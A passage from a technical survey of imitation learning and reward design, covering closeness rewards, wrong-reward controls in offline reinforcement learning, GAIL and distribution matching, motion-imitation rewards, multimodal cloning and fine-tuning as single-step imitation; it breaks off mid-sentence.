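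If the two rewards nearly agree wherever the policies go, the right-hand side is small and OT can't be much better. Dong and colleagues expect this for data of very low or very high quality. On the three replay sets, Min-Dist had a combined score of 200.16, against 160.99 for OT.

The theorem is less informative about the task itself. J measures the average OT reward, so the bound concerns how well each policy follows the demonstration, and two policies can follow it equally well and both fail at the task. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, known deterministic transitions and identical processing of the two rewards. But the running robots have continuous states, and the experiments squashed the OT and Min-Dist rewards with different settings. The study gives no computed value of the bound for any data set, so the bound is better seen as an aid to intuition than as a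 prediction.

### Good scores from wrong rewards

A good offline score under a closeness reward doesn't prove that the reward is good. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained five offline algorithms on deliberately wrong rewards in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They set every reward to zero, drew each one at random between 0 and 1, or reversed the sign of the true reward. They trained about 16,000 policies, including tuning runs.

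On the medium-quality hopper data, the algorithm ATAC scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with zero reward and 91.5 with the reversed reward, while behavioural cloning scored 53.3. The next table shows the total scores from Li and colleagues for three of the algorithms on the nine running data sets, where behavioural cloning totals 470.0.

| Learner | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
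| ATAC | 759.0 | 629.9 | 617.6 | 540.4 |
| Decision transformer | 638.1 | 613.3 | 626.8 | 620.9 |
| IQL | 663.2 | 438.8 | 416.1 | 375.9 |

For algorithms like ATAC, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to favourable data combined with pessimism about actions outside the data. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner in effect maximises whatever reward it has, subject to staying within the recorded states and actions in the long run. They call this a "survival instinct". If nearly every way of staying within the data is good, the learner does well whatever the reward.

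Suppose a log on the grid contains only the six successful routes. Any policy that uses only recorded moves reaches (3,3), so zero reward is enough. If the log also contains an episode of four waits, waiting becomes a recorded option, and zero reward gives moving no advantage over waiting.

A learner can also do well on the hopper and walker data with a poor reward, for a similar reason. An episode ends when the robot falls, so long recordings tend to be good ones, and a learner that avoids states where the data run out also avoids falling. The replay data for these robots are more varied, and ATAC's score on the hopper replay set drops from 101.5 with the true reward to 65.7 with zero reward. So although more diverse data usually help offline learning, they can make a good reward more necessary.

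Li and colleagues found the same robustness on robot-arm data they collected with MetaWorld's scripted policies. On door opening, ATAC succeeded every time with the true, zero and random rewards, and 95% of the time with the reversed one. They had marked success as a permanent end state, which makes successful episodes effectively endless and further biases the learner toward them.

IQL's results on the hopper and walker are harder to interpret. When testing wrong rewards on these robots, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls, and IQL did much worse without them even with the true reward. The three half-cheetah data sets give a cleaner comparison because their episodes never end early. On these, IQL totals 188.5 with the true reward and 131.9 with zero reward, while cloning totals 146.0.

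Dong and colleagues' four closeness rules total between 173.5 and 177.8 on the same three sets with IQL, so closeness labels do carry useful information. They help most on the set that mixes medium and expert episodes, where zero reward scores 56.5 and the closeness rules score about 90. They add little on the medium-quality set, where zero reward scores 39.3, random reward 42.3 and the closeness rules between 43 and 45.

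### Zero labels for the unlabelled data

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) studies a milder version of the wrong-reward test. The learner has a small data set with true rewards and a large one without, and it assigns zero, the lowest possible reward, to everything in the large set. In a medium-sized maze with 10,000 labelled expert steps, this scored 82.7, compared with 17.2 for the labelled data alone and 83.1 for true labels throughout. Methods that labelled the large set with a learned reward scored 0.

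The false zeros bias the learner, but the extra data help it learn what actions lead to. Yu and colleagues prove a bound that captures this trade-off. The extra data can help or hurt overall. For example, adding a million random steps to 10,000 medium-quality hopper steps reduced the score from 28.7 to 9.9. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that, for a class of linear problems, unlabelled data can improve the learner's knowledge of transitions but can't reduce its uncertainty about the reward.

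This method still uses true rewards on part of the data, so it isn't evidence that a learner can do without them. Dong and colleagues quote a total of 495.1 for zero labelling on the running data when demonstrations are scarce. In the same setting, the closeness rules total at least 661.62 with IQL, which is further evidence that their labels help.

### A control for forgiving data

Li and colleagues recommend training each offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one. To measure how forgiving a data set is, they divide the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst result under the three wrong rewards. A high value means that even a bad reward will look good. Using scores instead of returns, with 100 as the best, ATAC gets about 12 on the medium-quality hopper data and 1.7 on the corresponding half-cheetah data.

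Researchers who learn rewards from human comparisons have used similar controls. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, replaced all rewards with zero or a constant and found that many D4RL data sets were unsuitable for testing learned rewards. An earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), kept only tasks where these trivial rewards reduced performance by more than 25%. The only running data set it kept was the half-cheetah with random behaviour.

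*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) checks its data sets with zero, random and reversed rewards before using them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports IQL's scores with true rewards and with zero rewards beside its own results for every task.

For a closeness reward, the useful number is the share of the available improvement that it achieves:

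(closeness score − control score) / (true-reward score − control score).

All three scores should come from the same learner and data, with equal tuning. Combining IQL results from the two studies gives rough estimates. With zero reward as the control, OT achieves about 92% of the improvement on the mixed half-cheetah data and about 51% on the medium-quality data. With random reward as the control, the medium-quality figure falls to about 22%. If the true reward does no better than the control, as with ATAC on the medium-quality hopper data, the data set can't be used to compare rewards.

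A zero-reward control isn't enough when episodes can end early. SEABO's labels, for example, also reward the robot for staying upright. Replacing every label with the average label would test for this. Shuffling the labels among the logged steps would be a stricter test, because it keeps all their values and breaks only their link to the states.

Testing the problem of equally good solutions also requires a log with successes that look unlike the demonstration and failures that look like it. Suppose a log on the grid contains only two episodes, the mirror-image route to the goal and the route that stops at the corner (3,1). With the true reward, the learner reaches the goal every time. With zero reward, a learner that chooses evenly between the two routes reaches it half the time. OT, Min-Dist and Seg-Match all rank the failure higher, so a learner that maximises any of them never reaches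 the goal.

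## Matching the expert's distribution of behaviour

A learner that maximises a closeness reward can settle on the single behaviour that scores highest. Distribution matching is stricter because the learner must do each thing about as often as the expert does. This gives a guarantee that holds whatever the true reward is, but also makes the learner copy habits irrelevant to the task.

### GAIL's discriminator

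The best-known matching method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a policy and a classifier, called the discriminator, against each other. The discriminator estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the policy. (Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the policy.) The policy gets a higher reward for pairs with a higher D. The improved policy then collects new trajectories, the discriminator trains on them, and the cycle repeats.

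Let e be the share of the expert's time spent on a given state-action pair, and p the learner's share. The discriminator chooses D to maximise

e · log D + p · log(1 − D).

The derivative is e/D − p/(1 − D), which is zero when D = e/(e + p). It follows that

log D − log(1 − D) = log(e/p).

This log-ratio is positive for anything the learner does less often than the expert and negative for anything it does more often.

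Putting the best D into the discriminator's objective gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies. Ho and Ermon define this as KL(e, m) + KL(p, m), where m is the average of e and p, and KL(a, b) = Σ a · log(a/b) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the occupancies are equal, and never exceeds 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

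Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, keeping only about 50 state-action pairs from each demonstration. On the humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried, while cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. But thinning the demonstrations favoured GAIL. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that cloning is competitive when it gets the full trajectories, and report that GAIL can need as many as 25 million steps of practice, which rules it out for many real robots.

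### A reward that disappears

GAIL's reward depends on the learner's current policy. Suppose an expert on the grid splits evenly between the two edge routes, right-right-up-up and up-up-right-right. If the learner goes right on its first move 80% of the time, the log-ratio reward is ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.47 for going right and ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 for going up. If the learner then overcorrects and goes right only 20% of the time, the two rewards swap. GAIL therefore changes the policy in small steps and keeps retraining the discriminator.

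When the learner matches the expert exactly, D is 1/2 for every pair that either of them produces, and the log-ratio is 0. This is the zero reward from the classical inverse problem, which makes every policy optimal. A learner trained from scratch on the final reward would get no reward for going to (3,3). For pairs that neither the expert nor the learner produces, the ratio is 0/0 and the network's output is arbitrary.

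So GAIL's reward trains the policy but does not describe the task. If someone blocks (3,1) after training, the reward does not indicate that another route would be acceptable. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully classify GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

An entropy bonus would change this slightly, because the reward would have to balance the bonus at the optimum. Ho and Ermon used such a bonus on only one of their nine tasks.

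### A guarantee for every reward

The best argument for matching is that it works without knowing the reward. Suppose every trajectory τ has a return G(τ) between 0 and 1, and let E(τ) and P(τ) be the probabilities that the expert and the learner produce it. The gap in expected return is

Σ [E(τ) − P(τ)] · G(τ).

This sum is largest if G is 1 wherever the expert is the more likely of the two and 0 everywhere else. It then equals the total variation distance,

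TV = ½ Σ |E(τ) − P(τ)|,

which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The learner's return is therefore at most TV below the expert's, whatever G is. The return doesn't even have to be a sum of rewards for separate steps.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee for weighted sums of features follows the same logic. Ho and Ermon describe this family of methods as minimising the worst gap over a chosen class of cost functions. Total variation is the worst gap when the class contains every return between 0 and 1, so nobody has to choose the right features.

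GAIL matches occupancies rather than whole trajectories, so its guarantee is slightly narrower. If the reward for each of T steps lies between 0 and 1, the gap in return is at most T times the total variation distance between the average occupancies. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, as Ho and Ermon define it, is at least the square of that distance, so the gap approaches zero as the divergence does.

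### What matching costs on the grid

Two learners try to imitate the expert who splits evenly between the edge routes. One always goes right, right, up, up. The other takes each edge route in 45% of episodes and never leaves the start in the remaining 10%.

| | Always one edge | Each edge 45%, waits 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True return | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total variation from the expert | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.43 | 0.07 |
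| KL(learner, expert) | 0.69 | infinite |
| KL(expert, learner) | infinite | 0.11 |

Total variation distance from the expert is smaller for the learner that fails one time in ten than for the one that never fails. The bound on the gap in return still holds for both. The learner that waits has a gap of 0.1, equal to its distance, while the learner that keeps to one edge has a gap of 0, although the bound allows up to 0.5.

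The larger number is still meaningful because it covers rewards that the learner can't rule out. For example, the expert may alternate between routes because someone has to check cell (1,3) every so often. If the return is 1 for passing through (1,3) and 0 otherwise, the expert averages 0.5, the learner with two routes 0.45, and the learner with one route 0. Matching the expert's distribution protects the learner against such rewards, but on the grid, where the route doesn't matter, it lowers the return by a tenth.

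When the learner can't match the expert exactly, "matching the distribution" doesn't specify a single objective, because two divergences can rank the same learners in opposite orders. KL(learner, expert) is infinite for a learner that ever does something the expert never does, such as waiting, but only moderate for one that never uses half of the expert's behaviours. This makes it the better choice when one good solution is enough. KL(expert, learner), which cloning by maximum likelihood minimises, reverses that ranking.

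### Matching a single demonstration

All of this assumes that we know the expert's distribution, but one recording shows only one route. If the expert splits evenly between two routes, a perfect copy of the recording is at a distance of 0.5 from the expert. If the expert picks among all six routes at random, the distance is 5/6. If we compare whole trajectories, every other sequence of moves is at the maximum distance of 1 from the recording, whether or not it reaches the goal.

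Occupancies give more detail. The demonstration spends a fifth of its time in each of five cells, while a learner that waits at the start spends all its time in one of them, so the total variation distance is

½ · (0.8 + 4 · 0.2) = 0.8.

No successful route is further away than 0.6. Matching therefore penalises the loitering that scored a perfect 0 under the nearest-neighbour reward.

Other failures still come close to the expert's distribution. An episode that stops at the corner (3,1) is at a distance of 0.4, while the successful mirror-image route is at 0.6. If the log contains only these two episodes, matching ranks the failure above the success, as OT, Min-Dist and Seg-Match do. But a learner may mix the two, and its distance is still 0.4 if it stops at the corner at least a third of the time. It can therefore reach the goal in up to two episodes out of three without increasing the distance.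 Matching gives the mirror-image route some credit because that route visits (3,3), which is in the demonstration but not in the corner episode.

Ho and Ermon recognised that exact matching is impractical with few data. A finite sample omits most of what the expert might do, so an exact match would prevent the learner from ever doing it. In GAIL, a neural network makes the match less strict by giving similar scores to similar states. The score of an undemonstrated route then depends on which states the network scores alike, much as a proximity reward depends on the chosen distance.

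### Rewards that favour long or short episodes

The three common ways to turn the discriminator's output into a reward all give the highest rewards to the pairs that look most like the expert's. Their rewards differ in sign, however, which matters when an episode can end early, because by convention a learner receives no reward after the end.

| Reward | Possible values | At an exact match | Effect on episode length |
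|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | never negative | 0.69 | favours long episodes |
| log D | never positive | −0.69 | favours short episodes |
| log D − log(1 − D) | any | 0 | favours short episodes early in training |

Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner currently returns from state 2 to state 1 once before it reaches the goal, so half of its moves go from 1 to 2, a quarter go back, and a quarter go to the goal. The best discriminator assigns D = 1/2 to the move from 1 to 2, D = 2/3 to the move to the goal, and D = 0 to the move back.

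With −log(1 − D), these moves earn 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop earns 2.44 in total, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route. The learner gets nothing for the move back but collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 a second time, so it has no incentive to stop looping.

With log D, the reward is negative at every step, so a robot that could stay upright may get a higher return by falling over at once. The log-ratio reward can be positive or negative, but the discriminator can easily tell an untrained learner from the expert, so nearly all early rewards are negative. With this reward too, the learner can learn to end the episode before it learns to imitate.

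Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5 on the hopper task, where the agent earns more the longer it stays up. Each step then earned the same positive reward, which contained no information from the expert. The learner still reached a return of about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's and more than cloning achieved. Some of GAIL's success on such tasks may therefore come from its reward being positive.

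The positive reward failed completely on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by treating "finished" as a state with its own learned reward, which the learner keeps collecting after the episode ends. If the expert finishes early, the discriminator learns that being finished is typical of the expert. With this change, the learner quickly imitated the human demonstrators. The method also reuses old experience, which cut the practice it needed about tenfold.

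Every episode on the grid has four moves, so none of these rewards can favour longer or shorter episodes. The problem appears when the designer lets an episode stop on arrival at (3,3) and allows more than four moves.

### Matching with fixed data

GAIL needs fresh trajectories each time the policy changes, because the ratio e/p includes the learner's occupancy p. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2020), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, identified this requirement as the main obstacle to using older data and introduced ValueDICE, an early method that avoids it. Later offline methods compare the expert with the unlabelled data instead of with the learner.

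Let b be the occupancy of the data. Multiplying and dividing by b inside the logarithm gives

KL(p, e) = Σ p · log(p/e) = Σ p · log(p/b) + Σ p · log(b/e),

and therefore

KL(p, e) = KL(p, b) − Eₚ[log(e/b)],

where Eₚ is the average over what the learner does. Bringing the learner closer to the expert is thus the same as maximising the reward log(e/b) while paying a penalty for leaving the data. This reward doesn't involve the learner. A discriminator trained once, on expert data against unlabelled data, can estimate it, and it doesn't go flat as the learner improves.

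The reward log(e/b) depends on the logged data, so it does not describe the task either. Suppose half the logged episodes on the grid follow the demonstrated route and the rest wait at the start. Each of the four demonstrated moves then earns ln 2, or 0.69. If only a tenth of the episodes follow the route, each move earns ln 10, or 2.30, even though the expert and the task are the same.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, developed this idea for a few expert demonstrations and a larger set of imperfect ones. They observed that methods which use only the expert's data are very unstable, because those data include such a small part of the state and action space. *CEIL* (2023) writes DemoDICE's objective as

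−KL(p, e) − α · KL(p, b),

where α sets the strength of an extra penalty for leaving the data. With the identity above, this becomes

Eₚ[log(e/b)] − (1 + α) · KL(p, b).

The extra penalty pulls the learner towards the behaviour in the log. The best occupancy, if some policy can achieve it, is proportional to e^(1/(1+α)) · b^(α/(1+α)), a compromise between the expert's occupancy e and the data's occupancy b. For example, suppose the expert splits evenly between the two edge routes, while 90% of episodes in the log use the demonstrated route and 10% use its mirror image. With α = 0 the learner also splits evenly, but with α = 1 it takes the demonstrated route 75% of the time. The return stays at 1 because the expert never takes a bad route, and a route with e = 0 gets no weight however common it is in the log.

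*Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) describes training in three stages. The discriminator provides the reward, a second network learns long-run values from it, and the policy then clones the logged actions with a weight on each. An action gets a large weight if it leads towards expert-like behaviour later, even if the action itself doesn't look like the expert's. This is an advantage over filtering the log for steps that resemble the demonstration.

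Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, adapted the approach to demonstrations without actions. Their method, SMODICE, uses the ratio for states alone, log(e(s)/b(s)). The identity becomes an inequality,

KL(p(s), e(s)) ≤ KL(p(s,a), b(s,a)) − Eₚ[log(e(s)/b(s))],

because two policies can never differ less in their states and actions together than in their states alone. SMODICE minimises the right-hand side, which is an upper limit on the mismatch it cares about. It finishes training the discriminator before it trains the values, and the values before the policy, and so avoids the instability of networks that chase one another.

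### The coverage that matching needs

Both methods require b to be positive wherever e is. If the expert passes through (3,1) and no logged episode does, log(e/b) and the penalty for going there are both infinite, so the objective is undefined. Ma and colleagues assume that the data include every state the expert visits. They say this is much weaker than the usual requirement in offline reinforcement learning that the data include every state and action, and that it is a technical assumption that isn't needed in practice.

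Adding the demonstration to the log satisfies the condition if the demonstration includes actions. Without actions, the log must already contain the moves from each expert state to the next, and visiting the states isn't always enough. Suppose one logged episode stops at (3,1) and another goes right, up, right, up. Together they visit all five demonstrated cells, but neither moves up from (3,1). Weighted cloning has no example of that move, so the learner can't reproduce the demonstration.

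The opposite gap is more serious with a single demonstration. If the log contains a good route that the expert never showed, then e = 0 in some of that route's cells and the reward there is minus infinity. Adding unlabelled data doesn't help, because the zero comes from the demonstration. In practice a neural network gives a large negative number instead, and its size depends on how well the network can distinguish the route from the demonstrated one.

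Ma and colleagues also use SMODICE with examples of success instead of a demonstration. They treat these examples as the behaviour of an expert who teleports to the goal and stays there. On the grid, this expert spends all its time at (3,3). An agent following any of the six good routes spends a fifth of its time there, so each route's total variation distance from the expert's distribution is 0.8, while the distance for every failed episode is 1. Using one example cell therefore ranks the routes correctly, unlike using a whole demonstration, because the person who chose the example has already decided that only the end matters.

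Later work has criticised both halves of the offline objective. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, argue that offline matching can overfit a small set of expert demonstrations or end up imitating the poor data. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* argues that matching the data's exact distribution is too conservative when most of the data is bad. The grid supports the second criticism if the expert's occupancy is only an estimate. Once smoothing has given waiting a small positive e, the term b^(α/(1+α)) raises waiting's share more the more common waiting is in the log. Researchers are still extending the approach, and *DexDICE* (2026), for example, uses two experts to reconcile safety with performance.

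### Tracking one clip or matching many

Computer animation clearly illustrates the difference between staying close to a demonstration and matching the expert's distribution of behaviour. Animators want a physically simulated character to move like a recorded person. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) had the character track one motion clip frame by frame. Peng and other colleagues later replaced tracking with a discriminator.

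DeepMimic's imitation reward at each moment is

0.65 · pose + 0.10 · velocity + 0.15 · hands and feet + 0.10 · centre of mass.

Each term has the form exp(−k · squared error), with k equal to 2, 0.1, 40 and 10 respectively. The error is measured against the clip's frame for that moment, which makes this a proximity reward with the strictest possible temporal alignment. If one hand is 10 centimetres out of place, the hands-and-feet term drops from 1 to 0.67 and the whole reward by about 0.05. The policy also receives a phase between 0 and 1 that indicates how far through the clip it should be.

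The clip supplies the starting states for training as well as the reward. Each episode starts from a randomly chosen frame, so the character encounters the middle of a backflip before it can jump. The episode ends when the character falls. Peng and colleagues found that the random starts and early endings were both critical for the most dynamic movements. On a scale where 1 is perfect tracking, the humanoid scored 0.985 for walking, 0.729 for a backflip and 0.485 for a front flip.

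Tracking a recorded clip works well for a backflip, where the recorded movement is the task, but less well for crossing rough ground, because no clip shows that exact ground. DeepMimic therefore adds a separate task reward, such as one for moving in a given direction. When there are several clips, it scores the character against each and keeps the highest score.

Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, short for adversarial motion priors, objected that a single phase can't synchronise a character with many different clips. They added that a hand-designed error measure is hard to tune for every skill. AMP's discriminator sees two successive states and learns to output 1 for movements from the clips and −1 for the character's own. The style reward is

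max[0, 1 − 0.25 · (D − 1)²].

If e and p are now a movement's shares of the clips and of the character's behaviour, the best discriminator D outputs (e − p)/(e + p). The reward would then be 1 for a movement found only in the clips, 0 for one that only the character makes, and 0.75 for every movement when the shares match exactly. AMP's reward is therefore flat at the optimum, like GAIL's. It is also never negative, which encourages the character to prolong the episode. This does no harm here because most of the tasks end an episode when the character falls.

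AMP pushes the learner to match the variety in the demonstrations, but DeepMimic's best-clip rule does not. Suppose the clips show the two edge routes of the grid equally often and the learner always takes the same one. Under DeepMimic's rule, the learner earns the maximum reward. Under AMP, the discriminator's output D is −1/3 for the learner's moves, so each earns 0.56, while moves along the other route would earn 1, which gives the learner a reason to use both.

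Like DeepMimic, AMP adds a task reward that the designer writes:

total reward = w₁ · task reward + w₂ · style reward.

Separating the task reward from the style reward avoids much of the trouble with having only one demonstration. On the grid, the task reward could be 1 for reaching (3,3), with a small weight on matching the style of the recorded route. All six good routes would then score higher than every failure, and style would only affect the ranking among those six. The demonstration no longer has to define the task, but someone has to write the task reward, which imitation learning was meant to avoid.

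With AMP, the designer still has to decide what counts as similar. Peng and colleagues chose the discriminator's input features, such as joint rotations and the positions of hands and feet, and they call this choice vital. They also needed a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too sharply around the recorded movements. Each policy took 100 to 300 million steps of practice.

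### Transport-based motion rewards in 2026

A discriminator gives little guidance when the learner's behaviour doesn't overlap with the expert's. Zhu and colleagues explain that the Jensen–Shannon signal saturates in this case, which is common early in training. The discriminator may easily tell the expert from both a robot slightly off the demonstrated pose and one lying on the floor, so its output D is close to 0 for both. Optimal transport still distinguishes the two poses because it measures how far each has to move to match the expert.

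Transport gives a narrower guarantee than total variation. If the true reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states, the gap in total reward is at most L times the transport total. This bound is useful when the reward changes gradually, but weak for tasks such as furniture assembly, where the reward can jump. Total variation covers such jumps, but only by treating every difference in behaviour as equally serious.

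*Noise-Guided Transport* (Blondé, Candido Ramos and Kalousis, 2026) keeps GAIL's adversarial training but changes what the classifier measures. One network is trained to match the output of a second, randomly initialised network on expert data and to differ from it on the learner's data. The prediction error, h, gives the reward exp(−h). If h changes by no more than the distance between inputs, this training estimates the transport distance between expert and learner. The method performed well with as few as 20 recorded expert transitions, even on humanoid tasks. It doesn't solve the offline problem, because the learner must interact with the environment during training.

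Transport also has difficulty when more than one next movement would be right. The obvious reward matches the learner's recent movement to similar moments in the demonstration, averages what the expert did next, and rewards closeness to that average. Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, point out that the matched moments can come from different phases of a stride. If the leg swings forward in one and back in the other, the average is a leg that hardly moves, so the reward is highest for a movement the expert never made.

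Zou and colleagues illustrate the problem with two expert values, −a and a. A reward for closeness to the average has its maximum at 0, halfway between them. They instead use a transport score whose curvature at 0 is −1 + a²/ε, where ε sets how much the transport plan is blurred. If ε is smaller than a², the curvature is positive and 0 is a local minimum, so increasing the score moves the learner towards one of the two expert values. They train a network to predict this score at the learner's current movements and along paths from those movements to the expert's.

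The test used a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot and a single seven-second walking clip, with no reward for moving forward. After 50 million steps of practice, the robot walked at 0.727 metres per second when episodes started from poses in the clip, and at 0.338 metres per second when they started from a fixed standing pose far from anything in the demonstration. From the standing pose, it fell 129 times in 1,024 test episodes, compared with 243 for a version trained without the paths. Each method was trained only once, so small differences between methods are weak evidence.

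The final reward compares each movement's score with the median score of the robot's latest batch. A movement at the median always earns 1, so the same movement earns less as the robot improves.

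## Learning from examples when many answers are correct

Behavioural cloning has its own version of the averaging problem that Zou and colleagues found in motion rewards. Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle straight ahead. Half of the demonstrations steer left (−1) and half steer right (+1). If the learner predicts a single steering value a and minimises the squared error, its expected error is

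½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1,

which is smallest at a = 0. The learner drives straight into the obstacle, although every demonstrator avoided it.

A learner that estimates a probability for each possible action doesn't have this problem. If an expert on the grid goes right or up from (1,1) equally often, the learner gives each move a probability of 1/2, and either move is fine. Language models similarly assign a probability to each word fragment in a fixed list. But they can still go wrong when a question has many correct answers and the training data show only one.

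### Robot policies that keep several options

Robotics researchers have developed policies that can represent several distinct actions for the same state. Some use a network to decode a hidden random code into an action. Others, diffusion and flow-matching policies, gradually turn random noise into an action. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on four simulated navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 ways through the obstacles. Each policy had to plan the whole path from one image.

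Plain regression followed the average path and failed every time on all four tasks. The newer policies found nearly all the routes, but on the two tasks with 16 routes they succeeded only 37% to 52% of the time.

The difficulty with a hidden code comes from training. During training, the network computes the code from the demonstrated action, but a deployed robot has no demonstrated action and must draw the code at random. Training therefore penalises codes that reveal too much about the action. A code needs four bits of information to distinguish 16 equally common routes, and a strong penalty keeps it from holding that much. Datres and colleagues warn that the default penalty in ACT, a well-known method that uses a hidden code, probably produces policies with only one option.

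Policies that start from noise use a continuous network, so noise values between those that lead left and those that lead right must lead somewhere in between, possibly into the obstacle. The network can shrink this region of noise values by switching sharply from one route to the other. A flow policy did so on the two easier tasks and succeeded at least 99% of the time. On the two harder tasks it switched more gradually, about half of the noise values sampled between routes gave invalid paths, and its success rate fell to 47% and 41%.

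The same team trained a surgical robot to grasp tissue in either of two valid ways. A policy trained by regression averaged the two and never succeeded. Another policy lost one of the two options during training but still succeeded 85% of the time because, as on the grid, one good solution is enough if the learner uses it consistently.

Popular simulation benchmarks hardly test this ability. The team estimates that demonstrations in five of them contain between 1.0 and 1.25 distinct options per state on average. Plain regression remains competitive on these benchmarks. The estimate relies on a clustering heuristic, though it recovered the right number of routes on the navigation tasks. None of these policies helps when there is only one demonstration, because it contains only one option.

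### Fine-tuning as imitation with one step

In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a language model on questions paired with good answers. Training maximises the probability the model gives these answers, so it is behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse it as single-step imitation learning in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*. The state is a question x, the action is a complete answer y, and in the simplest case the reward r(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

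The learner receives m questions, each paired with one of its correct answers, and never sees the reward. Later it has to answer new questions, and any correct answer earns a reward of 1. A maths problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method or just in wording, but the learner needs to give only one.

The grid fits this description if we treat a whole four-move route as one answer to the question of how to get from (1,1) to (3,3). The six good routes are then the correct answers. Other questions might have different starting cells or blocked cells.

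Old questions tell the learner nothing about new ones without an assumption that connects them. Joshi and colleagues compare two:

- Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known set Π of policies. The reward can be anything.
- Under the reward-class assumption, the true reward belongs to a known set R of rewards. The demonstrator can choose among answers in any way.

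In both cases, the number of demonstrations needed depends on the logarithm of the set's size. The first assumption requires a model of how particular students write up their solutions, while the second requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

### Why a small reward class is the weaker assumption

If the demonstrator gives only correct answers, a small Π always yields a small R. Each policy in Π defines a reward that is 1 for every answer the policy might give and 0 for every other answer, so there are at most |Π| rewards. One of them comes from the demonstrator's own policy, and under that reward only correct answers receive a 1. A learner that scores 95% under it therefore answers at least 95% of questions correctly.

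The reverse doesn't hold. On the grid, an expert could choose evenly among any non-empty subset of the six good routes, which gives 2⁶ − 1 = 63 experts, all optimal under the goal reward. With ten such questions and independent choices, there are about 10¹⁸ experts for a single reward. If experts may choose among the good answers with any probabilities, there are infinitely many.

This comparison depends on the demonstrator being optimal. If some demonstrated answers are wrong, a reward that treats every answer the demonstrator might give as correct will also reward the demonstrator's mistakes.

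### Two failures of maximum likelihood

The simplest failure involves infinitely many possible questions, two answers (0 and 1) and two candidate rewards. The only correct answer to every question is 0 under r₀, while both answers are always correct under r₀₁. The true reward is r₀, so every demonstration shows 0. Both rewards fit these demonstrations, however many there are.

Maximum likelihood requires a set of candidate policies, and the natural choice is every policy that gives only correct answers under at least one of the two rewards. This set includes a policy that answers 0 to the questions in the training data and 1 to all others, since both answers are correct under r₀₁. This policy gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, so no policy has a higher likelihood, but it is wrong on every new question.

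For any sample size m, we can choose the questions so that this policy almost always fails. Suppose m = 1,000 and the questions are drawn uniformly at random from a set of 100,000. The training data contain at most 1,000 of them, so the policy is right at most 1% of the time. The set of questions has to grow with m, because if it were fixed and finite, the learner would see nearly every question once m was large enough.

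The policy that always answers 0 has the same likelihood and is always right. A real network trained only on zeros would probably answer 0 to new questions too, but this would be because of how the network generalises, since maximum likelihood does not distinguish between the two policies.

One way to break the tie is to keep a single policy for each reward, the one that chooses evenly among the answers the reward accepts. This leaves only as many policies as rewards. But the real demonstrator may have a favourite answer, in which case none of these policies matches the demonstrator's.

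Suppose the learner in the grid example considers the goal reward and a mistaken reward that accepts any sequence beginning right, right, up. The mistaken reward accepts three sequences, of which only right, right, up, up reaches (3,3). The demonstration is correct under both rewards, but the even policy for the mistaken reward gives the demonstration a probability of 1/3, while the one for the goal reward gives it 1/6. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the mistaken policy, which fails two times out of three. More data of this kind make the problem worse, since ten identical demonstrations favour the mistaken policy by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to one.

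Joshi and colleagues prove that the success rate of maximum likelihood can be arbitrarily close to zero. In their construction, the false reward accepts s answers, the true one accepts s + 1, and they share only the demonstrated answer. Maximum likelihood selects the false reward at every sample size and succeeds with probability 1/s. With s = 100, the learner is right 1% of the time, although repeating the demonstrated answer would always be right. Unlike the first failure, this one doesn't depend on how the learner breaks ties.

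### The weight-update learner

Joshi and colleagues propose a learner that looks for answers acceptable under many of the candidate rewards. Their method resembles one that Syed and Schapire published in 2007. The learner answers the questions one at a time. After each answer, it sees a correct answer, but nobody tells it whether its own was correct.

Every reward in R starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the learner adds up the weights of the rewards that accept each possible answer, and gives the answer with the largest total. After seeing the demonstration, it updates each reward's weight:

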